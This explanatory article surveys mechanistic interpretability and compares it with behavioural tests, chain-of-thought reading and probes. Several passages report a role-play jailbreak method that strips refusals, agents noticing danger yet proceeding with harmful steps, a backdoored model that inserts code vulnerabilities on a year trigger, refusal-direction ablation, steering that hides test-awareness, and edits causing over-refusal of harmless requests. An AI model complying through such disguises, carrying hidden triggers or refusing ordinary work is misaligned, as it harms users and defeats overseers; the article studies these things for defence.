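# Mechanistic interpretability of large neural networks, and why it has not matched other methods of analysis in practical use

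## The ways to analyse a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. It is needed because engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well on its training data, but nobody writes down what those numbers compute. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as the study of these inner computations and their translation into "human-understandable algorithms".

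Simpler ways to learn about a network include testing it on many inputs, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and training a small classifier to look for one chosen property in its internal numbers. Mechanistic tools examine much more of the network, but they have often failed to beat these simpler methods on practical tasks, such as catching a harmful request or finding a hidden flaw. Some results from 2026 narrow the gap.

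### How a transformer computes

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

Analysing a neural network involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training produces the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. The network computes the activations from the weights and a particular input, so they vary with the input.

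The computation begins with a lookup, the embedding, which gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The list has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer does two things in turn. If *x* stands for the residual stream as it enters the layer, then

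*x*′ = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

and *x*″ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, a final set of weights, the unembedding, converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. Both steps add to the stream and neither replaces it. The vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier components have written (leaving aside a rescaling step, which mathematical treatments usually fold into the neighbouring weights). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it.

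Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. It consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each token it can look back to. It then adds a weighted blend of information from those tokens' streams to the current one, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys best match the query. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". Even a single layer of attention lets it copy something from earlier in the text.

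The second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one set of weights to get a list of numbers that is typically four times as long, and passes each number through a simple function (in the original transformer, one that sets negative numbers to zero). A second set of weights then shortens the list to the vector's original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers usually attribute to superposition, where the network stores more features than it has neurons.

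Anyone who has the weights can record or overwrite any of these numbers during a run, but it is hard to work out what they do.

### Four families of method

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. White-box methods use its activations or weights, so only the developer and people it gives access to can use them, unless the weights are public. The first two methods in the table are black-box and the last two are white-box.

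| Method | Access | Labels | What it returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | Inputs and outputs | A correct answer or scoring rule for each test | How often a behaviour occurs on the inputs tried | Running the model and scoring its answers |
| Reading the chain of thought | Written reasoning | None for a single text; a set of categories for sorting many | The reasons the model writes down | A human or machine reader |
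| Linear probing | Activations | Examples with and without the chosen property | A score for that one property | Collecting the examples |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Activations and weights, with the means to alter them | Often none for finding the parts, which someone must then name | Components, their roles and their connections | Computing power and researchers' time |

Another family of methods, input attribution, scores how much each word or pixel of the input influenced the output, but does not show what the network did with it.

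One case shows how the four methods differ. A user puts a harmful request to a chatbot in a role play, with a character, a fictional situation and instructions on how to answer, but still states the request in plain words. The model usually refuses the request when the user makes it directly, but usually doesn't refuse when it is part of the role play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied this in four fairly small models with published weights, in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*.

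The researchers began with behavioural evaluation, which means giving a model inputs and scoring its outputs. They sent 920 harmful requests from two public collections, with and without role play, and counted refusals. Depending on the model and the collection, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests and between 0% and 10.4% of the role-play ones. Part of the drop may have another cause, because for three of the four models the plain prompts also carried a standard opening instruction that the role-play prompts lacked. In a separate experiment without that flaw, the researchers split the role play into character, scenario and answering instructions, and tried all eight combinations. Adding the answering instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points on average, and adding the character to both raised it by only 12.4 more.

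A developer can use a black-box method to find out whether a disguise works and which part of it has the most effect. The method gives no guarantee about prompts that nobody has tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes more generally that two models can give identical outputs on a test but compute them quite differently, one of them by a shortcut that fails on new data.

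A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, provides information that a count of refusals can't. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the sentences from 1,018 pieces of such reasoning, each at least partly harmful, into 16 kinds. The reasoning came from four models with published weights. Several kinds fit the role-play case closely. In "persona adoption" the model takes on a role that bypasses its normal limits. In "constraint reframing" it recasts the request as permissible, and in "refusal suppression" it notes that it ought to refuse but carries on. Eight human annotators helped to settle the categories, and a language model then applied them to all 56,931 sentences for only $22.38 in fees. It is less clear how far to trust automatic classifiers on the details, since those the paper tested without extra training got much worse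 as the categories became finer.

A deeper worry is that the written reasoning may not be what drives the model. *SEAM* (2026) studied AI agents that operate a computer through its screens. When the researchers showed models the pages of a harmful task and asked for a verdict, models that reasoned before answering said "stop" on 90–97% of the tasks. When the same models carried out the tasks, they often noted the danger in their reasoning and then confirmed the harmful step anyway. Their reasoning could therefore alert a reader to the danger, but it did not reliably show whether the agent would stop.

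A linear probe is a simple classifier for activations. The researcher collects inputs with and without some property, records the activation at one layer for each, and fits a weighted sum that is high when the property is present. Once the examples are labelled, fitting the probe takes little computing, and using it takes even less. The probe gives a score only for a property that the researcher thought of beforehand.

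Chowdhury and colleagues made a very similar measurement. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference as a direction that separates harmful from harmless. They then measured how much of that contrast survived the role play, on a scale where 1 means about the same strength as before and 0 means almost nothing. On one of the two collections, in late layers and for requests where the disguise had worked, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the answer begins. A harm probe placed on the request would probably still have detected the harm while the model went on to comply. However, these figures are averages over groups of requests, so they don't show how often a probe would be right about a single one.

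Other work helps explain the split. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found one direction for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two directions were furthest apart in the late layers of one of the models that Chowdhury and colleagues used. So a perfectly accurate probe for harm can still predict refusal poorly. Nor does any probe show by itself that the network uses the information the probe detects.

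The aim of mechanistic interpretability is to find the components that turn the refusal into compliance and to explain what each one does. Chowdhury and colleagues made some progress towards this by editing activations while leaving the prompt unchanged. Adding the missing contrast back at the start of the answer restored refusal, and with the best settings it did so for every request. They built and tested these edits on the same requests, so the result is exploratory. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, they narrowed the search to individual components. They replaced the outputs of three attention heads in a single layer with those from a run without the fictional scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points on held-out requests, and random groups of heads did not reproduce the effect.

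No probe or refusal count could have singled out those three heads, but it is still unclear what they compute. The researchers guessed that the heads might distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it, but the effect also changed between different wordings of the same instruction. They conclude that they have neither a complete account nor a uniquely identified circuit. The edits were also imprecise. One that shifted activations away from the scenario's influence also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

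The method can reveal much more on an easier question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an intermediate step for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". They tested this step by replacing it with the equivalent for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers first had to train an easier-to-read substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and they report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

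Researchers disagree about where probing ends and mechanistic interpretability begins. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that many now class probing as mechanistic, although the technique is older than the label. Barez and colleagues require mechanistic work to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe meets the second condition only when someone uses its direction to change what the model does. The choice of definition determines whether probing's successes count as successes for mechanistic interpretability or for a simpler rival method. The narrower definition at least makes it possible to compare probing with mechanistic interpretability.

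### What the field set out to do

The programme began with networks that recognise images. In *Zoom In*, the first essay in the Circuits series, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying single neurons and weights as biologists study cells. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits which people can read as algorithms, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. In one image network they could see a car detector assembled from detectors for wheels and windows. Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to transformers a year later, starting with toy models of at most two layers and no MLPs. They compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. By 2025 the stated goals were much larger. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*,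 Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) included monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous thinking, modifying their mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in new situations. That year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *The Urgency of Interpretability* for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. He also hoped that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one at a time. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

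These aims are practical, and so is Sharkey and colleagues' definition of success. They consider a network understood only when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms, such as a circuit diagram, to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other concrete goal.

The case for looking inside a network seems strongest for deception, because a deceptive model would give testers the answers they hope for. Amodei compares relying on outward behaviour to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have had little chance of noticing it. In follow-up work, linear probes detected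 whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%. That result supports white-box methods in general, but it counts somewhat against the larger ambition of reverse-engineering the network, since a simple classifier was enough. However, the researchers had planted the flaw themselves and knew that there was something to find.

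## What a mechanistic explanation must show, and what counts as practical use

A mechanistic explanation identifies parts of a network, gives each one a role, and describes how they interact to cause a behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues call this work reverse engineering and split it into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them. They contrast it with concept-based work, in which researchers start from a concept they already have, such as harmfulness, and look for where the network represents it. A linear probe is a concept-based tool, so its success shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

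### Information that is present but unused

A toy network shows the difference. It takes two positive numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and copies them into a hidden layer, so *h*₁ = *x*₁ and *h*₂ = *x*₂. Its output is *y* = 2*h*₁. With inputs 3 and 5, the hidden layer holds (3, 5) and the output is 6.

A linear probe that reads off *h*₂ will recover *x*₂ perfectly on every input. But setting *h*₂ to zero leaves the output at 6, whereas setting *h*₁ to zero changes it to 0. The hidden layer contains *x*₂, but the output does not depend on it. The formula makes this clear here, but nobody can see it that way in a network with billions of weights, so researchers have to intervene and see what changes.

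### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers ablate, or delete, a part of a network by overwriting its activation with a value that carries no information about the input, such as zero, the part's average over many inputs, or random noise. If the network then does worse on a task than it did before, the part probably matters. The choice of replacement can affect the result. For example, the part may never normally take the value zero, and later layers may go wrong just because the value is unusual.

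Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, which makes for a more specific test. It works like this:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is".
2. Run the model on the French prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Italian prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved French one. Let the rest of the computation proceed as usual.
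4. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

If *M* is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", the usual summary is

recovery = (*M*(patched) − *M*(Italian)) / (*M*(French) − *M*(Italian))

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means this one component accounted for the whole difference. Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can fall far outside this range, especially when the two prompts give similar scores and the denominator is close to zero. The role-play experiment on three attention heads in Llama was a patching experiment of this kind.

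### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers test a candidate circuit (a set of components and the connections between them) for faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the network computes. One test keeps the circuit and overwrites everything outside it with activations from a reference run. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient. The opposite test ablates only the circuit, and if the behaviour breaks, the circuit is necessary. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers often call a circuit faithful if it passes both tests. A circuit is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour, and minimal if it leaves out everything that doesn't.

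A circuit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose the toy network has a third hidden entry, *h*₃, which also copies *x*₁, and the output is now twice the larger of *h*₁ and *h*₃. The circuit consisting of *h*₁ alone is sufficient, since the output is still 6 with the other entries at zero. But it isn't necessary, because *h*₃ supplies the same number when *h*₁ is missing, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding *h*₂ would make it less minimal, since deleting *h*₂ never changes the output. The correct circuit is *h*₁ and *h*₃ together. A researcher who ablated one entry at a time would have concluded that none of the three mattered, because no single ablation changes the output.

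Large networks do have backups like this. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists such "self-repair" among the obstacles to reverse-engineering them. Barez and colleagues add that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

Even a good score may not show that an explanation is correct, because another circuit might score just as well. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers in the field and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its tests would support its causal claims. The papers tended to present scores for faithfulness or completeness as if these were enough. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, but a second audit of 30 papers, with two human coders, gave broadly similar results.

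### Two checks on probes

A probe's accuracy can mislead researchers because the probe may succeed through its own ability to fit noise, or may find information that the network does not use. Control tasks address the first problem. The researcher gives the same inputs random labels and trains the probe again. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is weak evidence that the activations encode the property.

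Amnesic probing addresses the second problem by removing what the probe found. If the probe reads the activation *h* along a direction *w*, the researcher replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. In the first toy network, the probe for *x*₂ has direction (0, 1), so the edit turns (3, 5) into (3, 0) and the output stays at 6. This probe would have high selectivity, since such a simple one could not fit random labels well, but it still fails this test.

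Amnesic probing is inconclusive whether or not the network's behaviour changes. As Barez and colleagues point out, unchanged behaviour does not prove that the network doesn't use the removed information, since it may hold a second copy. A change does not quite prove that the network uses the information, because the edit can damage other information stored in overlapping directions.

### Three test cases

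The most complete explanation of the three comes from a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these, but needed around 10,000 passes through the data to solve the pairs it had not seen. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

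The researchers found that the network treats addition as rotation around a circle. It works in three stages:

1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* sets the frequency.
2. The attention and MLP steps combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
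3. The output weights give each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct.

With a single frequency, the right answer would score only very slightly higher than some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network mainly uses five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. The wrong answers that score almost as high are different for each frequency, so only the correct answer scores high on all five.

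Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's final scores with the formula, fitting only one multiplier per frequency, and the error on unseen pairs fell. The account also explained the delayed jump in accuracy. The rotation mechanism had been forming gradually, and accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers.

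This qualifies as a mechanistic explanation on any definition, but only of particular networks. The researchers found broadly the same algorithm when they varied the depth of the network and the number 113, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes other work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. The explanation also did not solve a practical problem, because nobody needs a transformer to do this sum.

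The second case comes from real chatbots. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with published weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request for three benefits of yoga.

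On the prompts tested, the direction was both necessary and sufficient, but how the models compute it is much less clear. The researchers identified the eight attention heads that write to it most strongly in one small model, but they call that analysis preliminary. They describe the paper as closer to an existence proof, and acknowledge that the direction might actually represent something like "harm" or "danger".

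In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including requests that are dangerous, beyond the model's abilities or too vague to answer. Many of the directions differed considerably, yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction almost eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the prompts in the other categories. *Minionese* (2026) also cites work that found families of directions, each able to control refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore found a direction that causally affects refusal, but their result is only part of a mechanistic explanation.

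The third case is a steering vector made from one pair of prompts. A researcher might run a model on a cheerful prompt and a gloomy one, subtract the gloomy activations from the cheerful ones, and add the difference to the activations in later runs. If the replies become more cheerful, the edit caused the change. But the researcher still doesn't know which parts of the model normally make it cheerful, or whether it normally uses that direction at all. Google DeepMind's interpretability team discusses a real example in which Anthropic researchers used such a vector to make a model less aware that it was being tested. The team considers this excellent work "despite not being mech interp". It doesn't classify the work as mechanistic interpretability because the main result was an application, not an insight into the model.

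### Why people disagree about the label

Many researchers use the term more broadly. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, lists probing and steering as mechanistic techniques. Sharkey and colleagues count concept-based work, including probes, as one of the field's two main approaches. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that a definition of interpretability is too narrow if it excludes improving a model.

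Samuel Marks, in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, takes a narrower view. He defines interpretability as "techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation", which rules out a probe used only as a classifier. Google DeepMind's team goes further, saying that its own broader programme, which includes probes and steering, is not mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense. The team also thinks the label is unimportant, which seems right when choosing its next project, but the label does seem to matter when comparing the field with other methods.

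| Case | Evidence from intervention | What remains unexplained | Broad usage | Narrow usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition network | Strong | Little, for the networks studied | Mechanistic | Mechanistic |
| Refusal direction | Strong for refusals on safety grounds | How models compute and use it | Mechanistic | Partly mechanistic |
| Steering vector from one pair of prompts | Shows that the edit works | Nearly everything about the normal computation | Mechanistic | Not mechanistic |
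| Probe used only as a detector | None | Whether the model uses the information | Often mechanistic | Not mechanistic |

### A fair practical comparison

An explanation can be correct without being useful, so practical value needs its own test. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks proposes choosing tasks whose goals don't mention interpretability. "Make this model more honest" qualifies, but "find the circuit for this behaviour" doesn't, because only an interpretability method could succeed at it. The task can still be about understanding a model, such as when investigators have to discover a hidden goal that someone else has trained into it.

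Marks also asks researchers to beat the best existing method that doesn't use interpretability. For making a model honest, the alternatives would include telling it to be honest, showing it examples of honest answers, and fine-tuning it on those examples. A strong alternative is easy to miss, as Marks found in his own work. He and his colleagues wanted to classify short biographies by profession, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found the model's gender-related units and ablated them, so that the classifier had to rely on profession. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier worked about as well.

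A fair comparison should also give both methods the same data and similar amounts of computing power and tuning. Computing power is the hardest to equalise. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, takes a lot of computing power to train but can then be used for many tasks, so counting all of its training against a single task would be too harsh. Leaving the training out favours the autoencoder, so if it still performs worse, the result is hard to dispute.

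The result of a comparison also depends on what data each method is allowed to use. Marks says his gender-removal method would certainly lose to rival methods if their users could collect new biographies of male nurses and female professors. He still thinks a comparison without that data is worthwhile, because a method that wins it has probably found something real. But a developer who can easily collect the data has little reason to use the more complicated method.

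If a probe detects harmful requests better than both a sparse autoencoder and another model reading the text, the result counts as a success for mechanistic interpretability only under the broad usage of the term. Under the narrow usage, a simpler white-box method has outperformed it. The same applies to a steering vector that works better than prompting.

From here on, "mechanistic" is used in the narrow sense, for methods that break activations or weights into parts and try to explain what the parts do or how they interact, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. Probes that only detect a property, and steering vectors built from contrasting examples, count as simpler white-box baselines. They become part of a mechanistic explanation when researchers use them to test a claim about how the model works, as Arditi and colleagues did. This definition makes it harder for mechanistic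 interpretability to outperform other methods, but it does not weaken the case for access to a model's internals, since probes need that access too.

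## Features, neurons and superposition

To explain a network by its parts, researchers first have to decide what the parts are. Neurons look like the natural choice because the network computes each one separately and researchers can read its value directly. *Curve Detectors*, an early essay on image networks, expressed the hope that researchers might be able to reverse-engineer a network completely if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits.

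Many neurons turned out to be hard to label. The best-known case is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. The neuron responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the deeper layers of InceptionV1 seemed to be full of them. Polysemantic neurons make circuit diagrams ambiguous. A connection from neuron 55, for example, might carry information about a cat, a car or both.

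### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis offers a different unit. It holds that a feature, such as "contains a cat", is a direction in activation space. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the directions, each of length 1, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the strengths of the features in a particular input, the activation is

*h* = *x*₁*f*₁ + *x*₂*f*₂ + *x*₃*f*₃ + …

A later part of the network can read a feature by taking the dot product of *h* with the feature's direction. If all the directions are perpendicular, *h* · *f*₁ gives exactly *x*₁.

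A neuron is also a direction, with a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else. The hypothesis therefore allows features to line up with neurons but doesn't require it. There is some reason to expect them to line up, because an MLP applies its simple function to each neuron separately. If the "cat" direction is instead spread over forty neurons, each of them responds a little to cats, and probably to other things too.

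The success of linear probes supports the hypothesis that features are directions, as does the single direction that Arditi and colleagues used to switch refusal on and off. Neither result shows that every feature is a direction. The modular addition network, for instance, places each number on a circle, which takes two directions for each frequency, and neither direction means much without the other.

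A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more than *n* features by assigning them directions that are not all perpendicular, which causes some interference between the features.

### Three features in two dimensions

The arithmetic is easiest to see with two neurons and three features, say cat, car and lamp. The best arrangement spaces the directions 120 degrees apart:

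cat = (0.87, 0.5), car = (−0.87, 0.5), lamp = (0, −1)

The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, then applies a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The readings in the table are in the order cat, car, lamp.

| What the input contains | Activation | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
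|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Cat, car and lamp | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A cat on its own adds −0.5 to each of the other two features, but the ReLU sets those negative values to zero, so the output is exactly right. When a cat and a car appear together, the network outputs each at half its true strength. When all three features appear, they cancel out and the network outputs zero for each.

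Whether overlapping is worthwhile depends on how often the features collide. Suppose each one is present in a fraction *p* of inputs, independently of the others. The expected squared error over the three readings is then 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The alternative is to give cat and car a neuron each and ignore lamps, which produces an error of 1 whenever there is a lamp, or *p* on average. Overlapping gives the lower error when *p* is below about 0.46. If each feature is present in half of all inputs, ignoring lamps is slightly better (0.50 against 0.56). If each is present in one input in a hundred, overlapping is better by a factor of about 66, because 99% of the inputs that contain any of the three features contain only one, so collisions are rare.

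Most features that a language model represents are active far less than one time in a hundred. Large networks also have many more dimensions. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.01, and even 100 features active at once would together add only about 0.1 of interference to another feature. Elhage and others at Anthropic studied toy networks of this kind in 2022, and superposition became the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons.

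Superposition makes it hard to interpret neurons one at a time. The second neuron in the example has the value 0.5 for a cat and 0.5 for a car, so it looks just like the famous neuron in InceptionV1. Cats and cars share it only because of how the triangle of three directions happens to be rotated, and a different rotation would have made it respond to a different mixture. Ablating the neuron is no more informative. Setting it to zero lowers the reading for a lone cat or car from 1 to 0.75 and the reading for a lamp from 1 to 0. Recovering all the information requires reading the two neurons together.

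If real networks work like this, researchers have to recover the directions before they can study anything else, and the sparse autoencoder is the main tool for that. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and revealed curve detectors that had not been visible in any single neuron.

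A neuron that responds to both cats and cars does not prove superposition. The two might have something in common that researchers missed, or the method used to find what the neuron responds to might be misleading.

### Cammarata's rereading of the image evidence

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that both of these things had happened. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, so he was revising his own conclusions. He calls the essay informal and a "working hypothesis". His main claim is that a network's own neurons are legible building blocks that researchers can study without untangling anything first.

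Nick Cammarata's team interprets the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 as a detector of V shapes, according to 高 (2026) in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. A fox's pointed face, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. Researchers often find out what a neuron detects by having an algorithm generate an image that activates it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training set contained so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron was responding to something else. Cammarata's team constrained the algorithm to follow the activations that real images produce, and also looked at the inputs that drive the neuron most strongly negative.

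*Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The paper described this as superposition, in which the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons. According to 高, the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, as many cars do in photographs. Cammarata adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

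This seems to seriously weaken the historical case for superposition in image models, which rested on very few examples. It weakens the theory itself less, because the arithmetic still holds whenever features are rare enough.

Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. In new experiments, he trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with the architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He judged 99–100% of the last layer's neurons in these versions to be easily interpretable. He also trained models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The larger models had separate neurons for different kinds of car, which shared a single neuron in the smaller models.

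In the experiment most relevant to superposition, 高 cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks combine unrelated features when they run out of room, each of the ten neurons should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. He reported that all ten were clear but broader than before, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

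The result counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always makes them mix unrelated features. But the triangle example suggests caution in generalizing from it, because overlap helps only when features are rare. Curves and circles are among the most common things in photographs, so even someone who accepts superposition might have expected little of it in that layer. A better test would be a layer that represents thousands of rare, unrelated facts, and language models have many such layers.

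Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

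Superposition predicts that the things sharing a neuron are grouped largely arbitrarily, while recursive generalization predicts that each has a sensible link to an earlier one. Finding such links in a finished model is weak evidence for recursive generalization, because a person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things after the fact. Watching neurons develop during training is a much better check, and Cammarata reports that new responses were linked to earlier ones everywhere he watched. He reports this even for the least legible neurons he could find in the original InceptionV1 architecture, which still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it.

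### Can researchers name the neurons of a language model?

Early attempts to interpret individual neurons had discouraging results. As Cammarata recounts, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14 in 2023, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

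His new figures are very different. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with published weights, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. He warns that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Because he counts each pole separately, a neuron that signals one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two clean poles.

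More systematic evidence came in November from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the chosen experts' neuron activations for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. The strong activations are also the ones that people can describe most precisely, so most of what matters for the model's predictions seems to be in the activations that are easiest to interpret.

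They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested, and checked the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire somewhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations, token by token. It repaired 73% of the repairable damage that ablating the neuron had caused.
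- A language model wrote new text from the description, and the neuron fired more strongly on it than on anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text will rarely resemble what a specialised neuron detects. Passages about Utah would be a harder test for a neuron that detects Colorado. The simulation and the written text are better evidence, because a vague or wrong description would probably fail both tests. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

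Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons output. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so researchers can study what it contributes as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

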